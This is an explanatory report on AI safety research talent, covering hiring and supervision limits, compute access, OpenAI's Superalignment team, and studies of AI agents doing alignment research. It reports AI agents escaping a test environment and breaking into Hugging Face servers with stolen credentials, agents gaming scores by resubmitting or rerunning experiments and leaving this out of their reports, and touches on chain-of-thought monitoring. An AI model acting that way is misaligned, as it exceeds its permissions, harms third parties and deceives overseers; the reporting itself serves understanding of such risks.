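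In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many of them had more promising junior applicants than they could supervise. Even an organisation with money to hire can take on only a few juniors per senior researcher before the quality of supervision falls. Ma and colleagues similarly found that scientists' protégés were less likely to succeed when their mentor had more students.

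When supervision is scarce, a poor hire takes it away from other researchers. If a supervisor has time for four people and one of them needs the attention of three, two of the others will have to manage without help. Employers therefore look for people who can already work with little supervision. This protects their supervisors' time but leaves fewer places where a junior researcher can learn to work that way.

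Credentials do not reliably identify such people. One interviewee complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers put more trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or in praise from a colleague whose standards they know.

Suppose that 10% of applicants can work independently. If professors praise 95% of these applicants and 90% of the rest, a professor's praise raises the chance that an applicant can work independently from 10% to only 10.5%. Passing an interview that 80% of the independent applicants and 30% of the others pass would instead raise it to 23%. If a trusted colleague recommends 70% of the independent applicants and 5% of the others, a recommendation raises it to 61%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an employer might reasonably value a known colleague's opinion more than an excellent degree. But an able applicant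 who has never worked with such a colleague cannot get the recommendation.

The interviews provide impressions rather than measurements, and MATS has an interest in the conclusion because its fellows leave with this kind of reference. At some larger organisations, managers could have supervised more staff but could not get the positions approved, so supervision was not always the obstacle.

Even fellowships do not always show whether someone can work independently. Some employers said three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

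### Which kinds of researcher employers want

In 2024, yams and colleagues interviewed 31 people, and the interviews suggest that employers had little need for the kind of person Colbourn hoped to recruit.

| Employer or funder | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
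| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The AI companies had long lists of experiments and needed people to run them. Most small organisations had formed around one founder's idea and wanted help with that idea rather than a new one. As organisations grew, they needed people who could manage the researchers they already had. One of the interviewers later said that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors.

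Connectors are also hard to recognise. When asked whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, one interviewee replied that there were already many "who don't actually have very good ideas". A few interviewees thought a measure of general intelligence or a programming test would identify a promising connector. Most trusted long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks, which again take up senior people's time.

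A commenter compared asking organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Every organisation could have enough ideas of its own even if the field as a whole badly needed a new direction. This is a good reason not to treat the interviews as a measure of what would be most useful, but they do show that a gifted person with an original approach may have to found an organisation or find an unusual funder.

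In late 2025, employers still mainly wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations in the newer interviews expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experiments. These forecasts deserve some caution because interviewees in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need later.

### How an able applicant can be missed

Competition for supervised places is intense. In April 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reported that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, although it estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete one that year. MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors at a time. At that ratio, the year's expected fellows would need roughly 1,700 to 2,100 mentor slots, and the field would also need supervisors for those who then found jobs. Even so, many fellowships accept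 fewer people than they have room for.

In summer 2026 MATS received 2,203 applications, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage* (2026). Of these, 804 reached the stage where mentors choose, 189 made at least one mentor's list, and 126 (5.7%) got an offer. Kidd had earlier put the acceptance rate at about 15%, and even then he described many rejected applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers.

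Nadia and Omar are hypothetical applicants to MATS that summer. Nadia, who has an Olympiad gold medal and an outstanding PhD in number theory, applied to do experimental work but had trained only a few small neural networks. Omar was a good engineer with a year of relevant research. An AI model scored each part of an application. MATS combined the scores using fixed weights, and multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from the mentors' work. The weights below are real, but the scores out of ten are invented.

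| Part of the score | Weight | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 50% | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 7 |
| Machine learning engineering | 17.5% | 3 | 7 |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 4 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 7% | 10 | 6 |
| Soft skills | 15% | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | | **5.7** | **6.9** |

Nadia has perfect scores for research and mathematics but finishes well behind Omar. Choosing Omar may be the right decision for a 12-week project, since he can start at once and the pivot penalty suggests that Nadia's first work in a new field would suffer. But the result is much weaker evidence of which of them would do better work over ten years. Nadia might have had a better chance if she had applied for theoretical research.

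If Nadia did reach the mentors, her references would be from number theorists, but MATS found that those from AI safety organisations were the most useful references for predicting whom mentors ranked. A mentor with one place and three excellent applicants would also have to reject two of them, whatever their references.

Applications are a weak guide to how people will perform. In three earlier cohorts, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores* (2026) found that application information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Range restriction probably lowers these figures. But the analysis used several predictors on cohorts of fewer than 70 people each, which tends to make predictions look more accurate than they are.

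Nadia could apply elsewhere. With a 10% chance at each of four programmes, she would have about a 34% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent. Her actual chance is probably lower, because each programme would see that she lacks engineering experience and references from people the reviewers know. If every programme rejected her, she might work alone for a year and then apply for jobs, still without anyone in the field who could vouch for her.

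Rejection need not be final, since people who had applied to MATS before did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them got through the early stages. Nadia could use the year to gain engineering experience, or join a part-time remote project with a supervisor who could later write her a reference. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes could tell applicants who narrowly missed a place, and send the strongest of them straight to another programme's interviews.

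Even if Nadia received an offer, her mentor might not find out what she could do. Connectors often need a long time to absorb a field before they produce anything useful, and yams and colleagues warn that judging them by their short-term output can hold back their development. After 12 weeks, her mentor might know only that she was slower than Omar at running experiments.

Someone as famous as Tao would never have to go through any of this, because researchers would gladly make time for him. The system is more likely to miss very able people whom nobody in the field knows yet.

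### Working without a supervisor

Some people do important work with little supervision. Srinivasa Ramanujan taught himself mathematics in India, largely from a book that listed thousands of results with few proofs. In 1913, while working as a clerk, he sent a letter full of theorems to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge. Many were new and remarkable, but others were already known, and some of his claims about prime numbers were false. Hardy brought him to England, worked with him and taught him more about what counts as a proof. An earlier mentor could have saved Ramanujan from rediscovering old results.

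A century later, Yitang Zhang, an almost unknown lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, worked alone to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million, a result leading experts had failed to prove. But he had a doctorate, so he had learned the standards of his field long before.

The first people to work on alignment could not have had a supervisor experienced in the subject. Their example, like the famous cases of people who changed fields, does not show how often people succeed without one.

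Many people in AI safety work alone. About five months after a programme in spring 2024, MATS found that a third of its participants were pursuing independent research, even though mentors had chosen them. The finding does not show whether such work goes well. Kidd thinks independent research is a worse option than MATS for many of the able people MATS rejects. He recalled that many aspiring researchers moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022, when money was plentiful, and that very few got jobs.

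No published study seems to have compared the work of independent researchers with that of equally able supervised researchers. A simple comparison would exaggerate the harm of working alone, because organisations hire some of the best independent researchers, who then stop being independent. It could also miss the benefits of freedom, since someone with a strange but correct idea might never get to pursue it under a supervisor who thought it was wrong.

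Funders limit that freedom. Those who spoke to yams and colleagues had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals within a few established research directions and fewer speculative new ones. An independent researcher without a supervisor may therefore still have to work on a problem that someone else considers promising.

Zhang needed nobody to vouch for him because referees could check his proof, and a leading journal accepted it within weeks. An equally obscure person who believed they had found a way to align a superintelligence would first have to persuade a busy researcher to spend days trying to understand the idea.

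## Colleagues, computing power and the employer

A researcher who wants to know why the newest language model behaves as it does needs access to the model, chips to run it on, engineers, and an employer who permits the work. A mathematician, by contrast, can do important work with little more than time and a library. A safety researcher's output can therefore vary greatly from one job to another, which makes it harder to judge people by what they have produced so far.

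### Where scientists trained and where they work

Scientists at prestigious universities publish more than scientists elsewhere, either because these universities hire better researchers or because they help the people they hire to do more. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two explanations in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*. They studied 2,453 tenure-track computer scientists at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They rated a department's prestige by how well it placed its graduates in faculty jobs at other prestigious departments.

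The researchers compared people in pairs. In some pairs, both people worked at similarly prestigious departments, but one had trained somewhere more prestigious. In other pairs, both had similar training and publication records before they were hired, but one had got a more prestigious job.

| First five years in the job | Similar jobs, one with more prestigious training | Similar training, one with a more prestigious job |
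|---|---|---|
| Average extra papers | No detectable difference | 5.1 |
| Pairs in which that person published more | 52% | 57% |
| Average extra citations | 301 | 344 |

A doctorate from a famous university brought more attention but no more papers, while a more prestigious job brought more of both. However, in 43% of pairs the person with the more prestigious job did not publish more. The median gain in citations was only 112, so a few large gains account for much of the average.

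Way and colleagues also checked whether the top departments had just hired people who were already more productive. Among 555 recent hires, those who joined a department ranked ten places higher had published only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they started. The midpoints of the top and bottom fifths of departments are about 164 places apart, so at that rate their recruits would have differed by about 4.6 papers beforehand. In the first five years of the job, the gap was 17 papers. Departments at every level kept a similar share of their recruits, so the top departments did not get ahead by dismissing weaker staff.

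Hiring could still explain more than these figures suggest. People publish less before they have a faculty job, so a real difference in ability might produce only a small gap in publications by then. Way and colleagues acknowledge that hiring committees may also see evidence that is not in a publication record, such as unusually strong letters of recommendation.

### Larger research groups

*Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) examines what the better jobs provide, using data on 78,802 faculty members in 25 disciplines at 262 American universities. It separates the papers that professors wrote with their own group's students and postdocs from those they wrote without them.

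In 12 of the disciplines, professors normally publish with their group. They averaged 1.92 papers a year, compared with 1.05 in the other 13 disciplines. But professors in both sets wrote about the same number of papers without group members (0.74 and 0.78 a year), so the difference came from papers they wrote with their groups.

Prestigious departments can support larger groups. In disciplines where groups publish together, the most prestigious tenth of departments had 4.2 times as many funded students and postdocs per professor as the least prestigious tenth. Individual group members were hardly more productive at the top than at the bottom. Zhang and colleagues also followed 778 professors who changed university in mid-career. Three to four years later, those who had moved somewhere with more funded students and postdocs had groups about 0.9 people larger than those of similar professors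 who had moved somewhere with fewer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that group size largely explains the advantage of elite departments, but their own averages leave a substantial part unexplained. Each increase of a tenth in prestige was associated with 0.06 more papers a year written with group members and 0.04 more written without them, so about two-fifths of the rise came from papers that no group member worked on. Their comparison of scientists who moved measured group size, not the number of papers. They also had no data on when scientists won grants, and a scientist who has just won a large grant may find it easier both to move and to hire.

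### Judging talent from a publication list

Suppose two equally able professors would each publish 0.75 papers a year without a group, and each group member adds 0.4. The professor with two group members publishes 1.55 papers a year and the one with six publishes 3.15. An employer who counts papers could conclude that the second professor is twice as talented, when the whole difference comes from having four more group members.

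Zhang and colleagues found that professors with more funded students and postdocs tended to publish more papers as last author, but not more as first author. The last author usually heads the group, and the first author has usually done most of the work. First-author papers are therefore a better guide to what a person can do without a large group. They are less useful for judging a potential research lead, since running a group well is also a skill.

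An employer can also compare candidates with colleagues in the same position. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) did this for professors in the United States who had trained abroad. Overall, they published 1.13 more papers a year than other professors, and 0.09 more among the most-cited 1%. Compared only with people of the same rank in the same field, university and year, they still published 0.89 more papers, but their lead in highly cited papers almost disappeared, because it depended on where they were employed. This method can also hide talent if leading universities choose people who are likely to write highly cited papers, since the colleagues being compared would then differ less in talent (range restriction).

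Citations may exaggerate the difference between workplaces more than paper counts do. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* reports that, in six scientific fields, researchers at elite institutions published only 8.5% more papers in their first 15 years than researchers elsewhere, but received 62% more citations. These figures are not adjusted for co-authors.

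Some evidence suggests that research productivity depends more on the individual than on the workplace. *The European research elite* (2025) found that institutional factors were weak predictors of who was among the most productive academics in 11 countries, and suggests that some people have an inner drive to do research wherever they are. It relied on academics' attitudes, behaviour and perceptions, which may be a poor measure of what their employers provide. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) followed 320,000 scientists and found that most who were highly productive early in their careers stayed that way. Lasting talent could explain this, but so could a good first job that leads to a good second one.

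### What a safety researcher cannot supply alone

Theoretical safety research needs the least equipment. ARC's test networks are tiny by current standards, and agent foundations research can be done without a computer. Many experiments are also possible outside the large companies. The researchers who fine-tuned models on insecure code used an open model that anyone can download. They also used GPT-4o, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune through a paid service without seeing its weights.

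The $12,000 that MATS gives each fellow for computing covers a lot of work like this. If a powerful chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the money buys 4,000 hours, enough to run eight chips for about three weeks. A company with 100,000 such chips uses that much computing in less than two and a half minutes. A fellow can test an idea on a small model but cannot find out whether it still works when a company trains its largest model.

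More money would solve only part of the problem, because large models run on many chips at once and need experienced engineers to keep them running. A theorist may need an engineer even for a simple idea. For example, Aaronson designed his watermark, but Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built the prototype.

Some safety questions are almost impossible to answer from outside an AI company. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read it for signs that the model is planning something harmful, and researchers call a model "monitorable" if this works reliably. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, studied why monitorability had fallen in the company's Astra models. An outsider who could see the reasoning might be able to measure the fall, but finding the cause could require the training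 data, copies of the model from different stages of training, and enough chips to repeat part of the training with one thing changed.

Outside organisations sometimes get closer access. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and it published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'.

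If OpenAI keeps this promise, evaluators could study things that once required a job at the company. But the arrangement is for evaluators that work with OpenAI, so a gifted researcher working alone would still have to join one. OpenAI could also narrow the access later.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Joining a company may give a researcher access to computing power, but doesn't guarantee it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The appeal for recruits, which resembled Colbourn's proposal, called for "the world's best minds" and urged successful machine learning researchers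 who had never worked on alignment to switch to it.

The team lasted about ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported the accounts of about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20%, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

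Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on when the computing power was due. One source said nobody had told the team whether the 20% would come evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. On an even schedule, the team should have received about 4% of the total in ten months, so receiving far less than 20% does not by itself prove a breach. The repeated refusals are stronger evidence that the work had low priority. Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

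Internal politics also seem to have mattered. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to remove Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever did not come back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Five sources said the shortage worsened after that, although another said it had existed from the start.

Leike resigned in May 2024, soon after the announcement that Sutskever was leaving. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left, including Kirchner and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

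Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theorising about future systems to testing models under development. Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the companies argued that safety work is better done throughout an organisation than in isolation, while critics thought a separate team was more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that a separate team can lack both.

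By most of these accounts, the team's members could do less after November 2023, although they were as talented as before. Nobody knows what they would have discovered with more chips.

### From a finding to its use

Even with enough chips, a researcher at a company usually cannot decide whether the company uses their work. Training from human feedback, which Christiano helped develop, is the clearest case of a company adopting its safety researchers' work. In 2022 OpenAI's alignment researchers applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that often failed to do what users asked. People preferred answers from a version trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to answers from the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI made models trained this way its default for customers.

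The method was easy to adopt because it also made the product better. Aaronson's unused watermark offered customers no such benefit.

Protecting monitorability could put a company at a greater disadvantage than adding a watermark. If a new design made a model more capable but its reasoning harder to read, safety researchers might advise the company to give up the design while competitors went ahead. Mikita Balesni, another OpenAI researcher, worked on commitments between companies that could reduce this disadvantage. Besides skill at experiments, his job required him to persuade senior people at OpenAI and talk to people at other organisations.

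### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who helped lead a programme on making the case that a system is safe. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said they had acted within the company's norms as they then stood, and each described a different situation:

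- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said a manager told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said he had kept his managers informed about his work with other companies and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.
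- Wang said the reason given to her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received permission to do so for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed the access when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

They also denied having told the press about concerns over monitoring the Astra model.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work requires a high degree of trust. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

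Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. A company can have good reasons to keep information confidential, such as preventing misuse of its models. But unclear rules can harm safety research even when nobody has broken them, because a researcher who does not know which conversations are allowed may stop asking outside experts for help. The three feared that their former colleagues would do this. They asked OpenAI to set out how its staff may work with outside safety organisations, and not to use the dismissals as a reason to reduce METR's access.

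Korbak can still study chains of thought in open models. To continue his work on why Astra became harder to monitor, he would need OpenAI to give him access again.

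## Whether others or AI agents would have done the work

Someone can do excellent safety research and still change little if another person would have done it almost as well. A person's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened with their work and what would have happened without it. A simple estimate for someone considering a job is

$$C = V - R - E$$

Here $V$ is the value of the person's work in the job, $R$ is the value of the work the next-best candidate would have done in it, and $E$ is the value of what the person would have achieved elsewhere.

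### A close runner-up and a neglected direction

Leila, a hypothetical engineer, has an offer from an AI company to run experiments on an existing safety method. Over two years, her work there would be worth 10 units and the runner-up's 9. If she would otherwise leave the field, her contribution is $10 - 9 - 0 = 1$. If she would otherwise do safety work worth 3 units somewhere else, her contribution is $10 - 9 - 3 = -2$, and she should let the runner-up have the job.

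The formula leaves out what the runner-up does after losing the job. If that person would do safety work worth 2.5 units elsewhere, Leila's contribution rises from −2 to 0.5. An employer who turns away good candidates therefore does less harm when other organisations can hire them.

Leila could instead pursue an idea of her own that nobody else would have tried. She estimates that it has a 10% chance of success and would be worth 60 if it succeeded, so its expected value is 6. With no runner-up, her contribution is $6 - 0 - 3 = 3$. This is more than she would contribute at the company, even though the work there has a higher expected value. But other people may have ignored the idea because it is bad. If its real chance of success is below 5%, she would do better to take the other safety job.

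When a job attracts many applicants, the second best tends to be close to the best. In the earlier version of Shockley's model, with eight independent factors, output is very unequal, yet the best of 2,000 applicants would on average produce only about 1.4 times as much as the second best. That figure assumes the employer can rank applicants perfectly, and the expected gap between the person hired and the next choice would be smaller otherwise.

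### The value of two years

Most research lies between Leila's two cases, because somebody else would eventually get the same result. The value of getting it early then depends on how much time is left. Suppose a safeguard helps only if it exists before the first dangerous AI system does, and a gifted researcher would finish it in one year while others would take three. If the dangerous system is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, the chance that it arrives between the first and third years is 5%. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, the chance is 40%, which makes the same head start worth eight times as much.

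*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, a two-year delay allows as much progress as four years did before.

Short timelines also reduce the value of slow work. If a dangerous system will arrive within five years, a programme that needs ten contributes nothing by this measure, even if nobody else would have attempted it.

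### Discoveries made more than once

Scientists have often made the same discovery independently, which suggests that if one person had not made a discovery, someone else usually would have. The sociologist Robert Merton called these discoveries "multiples". William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of them in 1922. Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) notes that people had been independently rediscovering the idea of multiples itself for centuries. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his earlier claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery that only one person made is the exception that needs explaining.

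One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that others later made. In 1781 he found the relation between voltage and current now called Ohm's law, but told nobody. Georg Ohm rediscovered it and published it in 1827, 46 years later.

Merton still thought individuals mattered. He noted that historians know who solved a problem but rarely know how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many people it takes to make a discovery likely. If too few work on a problem, its solution "may become anything but inevitable". He described a genius as the equivalent of many less talented scientists, because a single genius often made discoveries that it took many other people to repeat.

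Suppose each ordinary researcher has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem within ten years, and a genius is worth ten of them. Adding the genius to 30 ordinary researchers raises the chance of a solution from about 96% to 99%. Adding the genius to only two raises it from 19% to 72%. A brilliant recruit therefore adds most where few others are working on the problem, which is still the case in parts of AI safety.

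Merton also thought that duplicated work is often useful, because a second discovery helps confirm the first and makes other scientists more likely to notice it. In a field with few ways to check an idea, two researchers who reach the same conclusion separately give others some reason to take it seriously, though they may share a mistaken assumption.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's claim on more than 40 million papers. They counted papers as multiples if those papers independently displaced the same older paper in later citations. They found that breakthroughs usually came as multiples, which supports Merton's main argument. But the number of papers per breakthrough varied more than his statistical model predicts, and a few breakthroughs had very many. The measure may also exaggerate how replaceable scientists are, because two papers can displace the same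 older one by improving on it in different ways.

### Star scientists and everyone else

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought that science advances largely through small contributions from mediocre people, a view sociologists call the Ortega hypothesis. If it is true, recruiting many competent researchers matters more than recruiting a few brilliant ones. Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested it in 1972 by examining whose work physicists cite, and found that most of the credit went to a small elite. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) cites the Coles for the view that only a tiny minority of scientists advance science through their published research.

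Citations can omit a technician's help or a colleague's warning. Even a complete list of contributors would not show who was irreplaceable. For example, it would include Ohm, although Cavendish had discovered Ohm's law before him.

Azoulay and his colleagues looked for the effect of individuals by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared the narrow subfields in which each had recently published with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. After the death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 9% more. The increase grew over time and made up for the whole loss after five years. An earlier study by Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang had found that a star scientist's co-authors produce less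 after the star dies, especially if they worked on similar topics.

The work outsiders did to fill the gap included important work. Their papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while those in the least-cited quarter did not increase. Many of the outsiders came from other fields, and they tackled central questions by drawing on different earlier research. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars before. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders away.

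A Fields medallist who moved to AI safety could make collaborators more productive and also discourage people with a different approach. The formula for $C$ includes neither effect. The discouraging effect may be weaker in AI safety than in medicine, because fewer outsiders are waiting to enter. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that are organised very differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny.

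These studies seem to disagree partly because they address different questions. Merton asked whether a discovery would eventually happen without its discoverer. The Coles asked who had produced the work that others used. Azoulay and colleagues examined what happens when a leader disappears from a subfield that already has that person's results. The same scientist could belong to the elite, make a discovery ten years before anyone else would have, and later discourage newcomers. None of the studies shows what a subfield would have looked like if its star had never entered it, which is what a recruiter most needs to know.

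### AI agents on well-defined failures

The next-best candidate for some safety work is now an AI agent. The Anthropic study of ten alignment failures, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far agents could do it without people. For each failure, the process was as follows:

1. Four agents read the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
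2. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each proposed a way to train the failure out of a small model, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another AI system read the code and rejected any method that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used the test questions.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests and checked that the model's general abilities had not dropped. All five agents could see the score, and they repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours.

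The overall score was a geometric mean, which favors methods that improve on every test. A method that closes 64% of the gap to a perfect score on one test and 16% on another scores $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.16}$, or 32%. One that closes 80% on the first and nothing on the second scores zero, although the ordinary average is 40% for both methods.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea improved every test without damaging the model's general abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

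The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs and were judged on the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that attempt was. If 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a random error of 3 percentage points, the highest would be about 8 points too high.

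In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and 30 from the agents' own. The two sets did about equally well, so an experienced person's starting idea added little once agents could run experiments. The agents still relied on earlier human research, since every run had the literature survey. When the team removed the survey in a single trial on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the score fell from about 29% to 21%.

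The agents may also be useful on more advanced models. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on this data raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the score covered only the ten failures in the study, and the agent had been trying to raise that score.

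Well-defined failures suit agents because someone has already decided what counts as success and built a way to measure it. Each attempt also takes little time and money, so agents can make up for poor judgement by trying many methods. If one method in 50 works well, a person who tries three has about a 6% chance of finding one, while agents that try 150 have about a 95% chance. Agents also don't need to be very original. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which builds on published work.

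These advantages disappear when nobody has a test for the failure, or when it appears only after an AI system has worked for days. Agents may also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. They caught and excluded these cases, but a system that tried harder to avoid detection might succeed.

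### AI agents on open-ended research

Agents did much worse when they had to decide what would count as a good answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model built for tabular data is given data unlike the data it was trained on. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and access to powerful chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

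The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing servers. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Yet the researchers gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The main problem was judgement. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, many of them similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method would work, which one of the authors called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished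 with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The work had some value. In the study of personas, the agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make the model misbehave more widely. This is a small but interesting addition to Betley and colleagues' experiment on insecure code.

Two questions are too few to show how well agents do research in general. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same faults.

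*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a related weakness on a task that did have a numerical score. Two models were asked to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Each had 3,000 hours on powerful chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Claude Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number, and their reports included little or nothing about the reruns.

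So a clear score is not always enough. The agents at Anthropic were improving small models that still had obvious failures, and adaptations of published methods worked well. Epoch's agents started from a strong existing technique, and beating it by much required a new idea. The AI company Prime Intellect also had agents compete to raise a score, and the winning methods all resembled published ones.

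Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still did not fully match the results of the human technique, even though it was probably in their training data. But Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have. Someone who starts a five-year project will probably be competing with much better agents before it ends.

### Whether automation makes exceptional people more valuable

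Exceptional ability adds less when AI agents can do nearly the same work. If a champion programmer spends a year reducing a failure that already has good tests, $R$ is now what a team of agents would have achieved in a few days. The programmer may therefore add little, even if they are far better than any other human applicant.

Agents may also later solve problems that are too hard for them now, in which case a researcher who solves one today only brings the solution forward by a few years. Those years could still be decisive, because the same improvements that let agents do safety research may let them build more capable AI, and dangerous systems could arrive before agents have solved the problem.

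On the other hand, agents let a person with good judgement direct much more work. Suppose 30% of the projects one researcher chooses prove worthwhile, compared with 20% for the next-best candidate. If each can complete two projects a year, the better researcher produces 0.2 more worthwhile projects a year. If agents let each complete 20 a year, the difference grows to 2 a year.

That tenfold gain depends on someone being able to check the results. Agents can produce misleading reports, so a careful researcher may have time to verify only four projects a year. The difference would then be 0.4 instead of 2. There would be no difference if agents learned to choose projects as well as the better researcher does. So far, though, even the best model in *TASTE* was barely distinguishable from guessing when it compared safety proposals.

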